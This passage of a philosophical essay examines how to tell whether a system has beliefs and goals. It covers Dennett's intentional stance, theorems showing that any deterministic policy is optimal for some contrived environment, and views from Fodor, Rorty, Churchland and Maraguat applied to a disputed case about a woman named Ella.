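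Biehl and Virgo propose to decide whether a system can be interpreted as an agent by checking whether the interpretation is consistent, instead of comparing predictions, as Dennett did. But contrived interpretations can also be consistent. For any deterministic machine, an observer can say that the world has one hidden state for each internal state of the machine, that the two always change together, and that the machine is always certain which state the world is in. He can add that the machine gets a reward for giving exactly the output that it does give in each state. Every belief then follows from the last by Bayes' rule, and every output is optimal. The consistency check rules out many careless attributions, but it can't replace Dennett's comparison, because it doesn't distinguish a dog from a puddle.

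### What the theorems about optimal policies assume

McGregor and colleagues ignore a system's internal state and work only with its policy. They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, and that a policy is the single best one for some imagined environment if and only if it is deterministic.

A policy that involves chance can tie for best but can't be the only best policy. Suppose a mouse turns left 70% of the time. Its chance of success is a weighted average of its chances if it always turned left and if it always turned right, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as the mixture.

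For the other half, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, build an environment to fit any deterministic policy. Each step has a three-in-four chance of success, as long as the system has so far done exactly what that policy would do. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy is bound to succeed eventually, while one that departs from it at the first step has a one-in-four chance of never succeeding. If there is only one possible input and the system departs at the tenth step, its chance of failure is one in 4<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million. Any departure leaves some chance of failure, so the original policy is the only perfect one.

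In terms of beliefs, the system thinks it will lose all hope of reaching its goal unless it does exactly what it does. This is a more extreme version of the belief attributed to the lectern, and anyone can attribute it to a clock or a dripping tap.

The theorems assume that time passes in steps, that there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and that the observer knows what the system would do after any series of inputs. The goal must be to make success happen at least once. The results depend mostly on two further assumptions. The observer may choose the beliefs and the goal together, so the attributed environment need not resemble the real one, and the system may have unlimited memory and computing power.

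If an agent has no memory, its uniquely best policy need not be deterministic. McGregor and colleagues show this with a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs the second, but he can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he drives on for ever. Without memory, his uniquely best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a ½ × ½, or one in four, chance of taking the second.

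Because the observer chooses both the beliefs and the goal, he can often make up for a change in one by changing the other. Suppose a woman leaves a message on a friend's answering machine, which has probably recorded it, and she wants only that the friend hear from her at least once. If the message got through, nothing she does next affects her goal, so she should plan for the case in which it didn't, even if that is unlikely. An observer can say either that she believes the message failed or that she thinks it probably got through and acts on the only possibility in which her choice matters. McGregor and colleagues prove in general that both ways of updating the attributed beliefs remain permissible. In classical decision theory, the utility functions that fit a person's preferences are rescalings of one another, whereas the attributions in this framework can differ in kind.

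None of this refutes Dennett's claim that treating a system as a rational agent works much better for some systems than for others. The theorems establish that an attribution exists, whereas Dennett was comparing attributions with rival descriptions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks this comparison and can't yet rank attributions. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does. Such an explanation saves the observer no bits, because specifying the environment that fits a policy requires specifying the whole policy.

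The theorems do rule out a simpler test, on which a system has a goal if its behaviour is optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" and regard it as a challenge to attempts like *Agents and Devices* to detect agents from behaviour. One reply is that the method in *Agents and Devices* weights goals by their plausibility or simplicity before taking the behaviour into account. But this reply depends on the weights, and the theorems don't show how to choose them.

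### What there is to be right about

Philosophers disagree about what would make Jones or Brown right about Ella. Dennett ordered five positions by how real beliefs are according to each, and the table applies his descriptions of them to Ella's case.

| | What beliefs and desires are | What would settle the dispute about Ella |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language | Which sentences are in her head |
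| Donald Davidson | Real states that interpreters can describe on different scales | Nothing needs settling if the two accounts describe the same facts |
| Dennett | Real patterns in what she does | Often her further behaviour, but possibly nothing |
| Richard Rorty | Patterns in the eye of the beholder | Only which way of talking people prefer |
| Paul Churchland | Terms of a theory that neuroscience will replace | A better theory, which may support neither man |

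Fodor's view has the merit of explaining why we can predict people at all. A clean pattern in noisy data often comes from a clean process, as Dennett admitted. The program that printed his frames made a perfect bar code and then added the noise. If Ella's brain were like that, either Brown or Jones would have misread it.

Dennett argued that many small processes can together produce a regular pattern that none of them contains. In his second set of frames, for example, a majority rule sharpened blurred clusters of dots into bars. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. A chess program might bring its queen out early in game after game although no line of its code mentions doing so. Another program might contain an explicit score for winning the queen. Fodor's account of goals seems true of the second program and false of the first, so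 it works better as a hypothesis about particular systems than as a definition of having a goal.

Churchland admired the predictive power of everyday psychology but expected it to be abandoned. He compared what a person says to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. Dennett liked the comparison because it explains why beliefs look more definite than brains do. Words come in separate units, so putting a state into words makes its boundaries look sharp. Ella's state of mind may not have fit either "intending to kill herself" or "not intending to", and Jones and Brown may have disagreed partly because they had to choose one. But Dennett didn't think extra accuracy was always worth the effort, and he offered to bet against anyone finding a better all-purpose system.

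As Dennett understood him, Rorty could say that everyday psychology seems to succeed only because its users encourage one another. Dennett answered that people navigate the coast of Maine better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. This is a strong reply if Rorty meant that any popular description is as good as any other.

Rorty also made a less vulnerable point, that beliefs have the same status as everything else. In *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Edgar Maraguat explains that for Rorty every object becomes a "centre of descriptive gravity", and he thinks Dennett should have moved some way towards this view. Dennett had argued that Martians who see only particles miss the sale of shares. Maraguat replies that the same is true of rusting. Someone who follows every atom but doesn't see how many other arrangements would have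 counted as the same oxidation has missed a real pattern in chemistry. If goals are patterns that we group together for our own purposes, so are chemical reactions, and this is no reason to call either of them unreal.

Dennett declined to put everything on the same level, insisting against Rorty that the Federal Reserve's owning the gold in Fort Knox differs from everybody's believing that it does. But he eventually accepted the philosopher Don Ross's slogan that to be is to be a real pattern. Maraguat adds that Dennett still claimed not to know what his theory implied about what exists. The philosopher John Haugeland had traced the trouble to Dennett's treating a pattern sometimes as an arrangement of elements, which is there whether or not anyone could spot it, and sometimes as something that an observer could recognize.

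*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel and co-authors, similarly argues that agency as a whole has to be measured relative to a frame of reference, because the properties that make something an agent, such as having a boundary and having goals, depend on the frame too. This need not make agency a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and both speeds are objective.

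Frames can explain why a householder and a repairman give different accounts of the same thermostat, since they draw its boundary differently and want to know different things. But frames don't explain why Jones and Brown give different accounts of Ella, because the two men use the same vocabulary and want to predict the same actions. If their accounts predict equally well, choosing a frame won't tell them whether she meant to kill herself.
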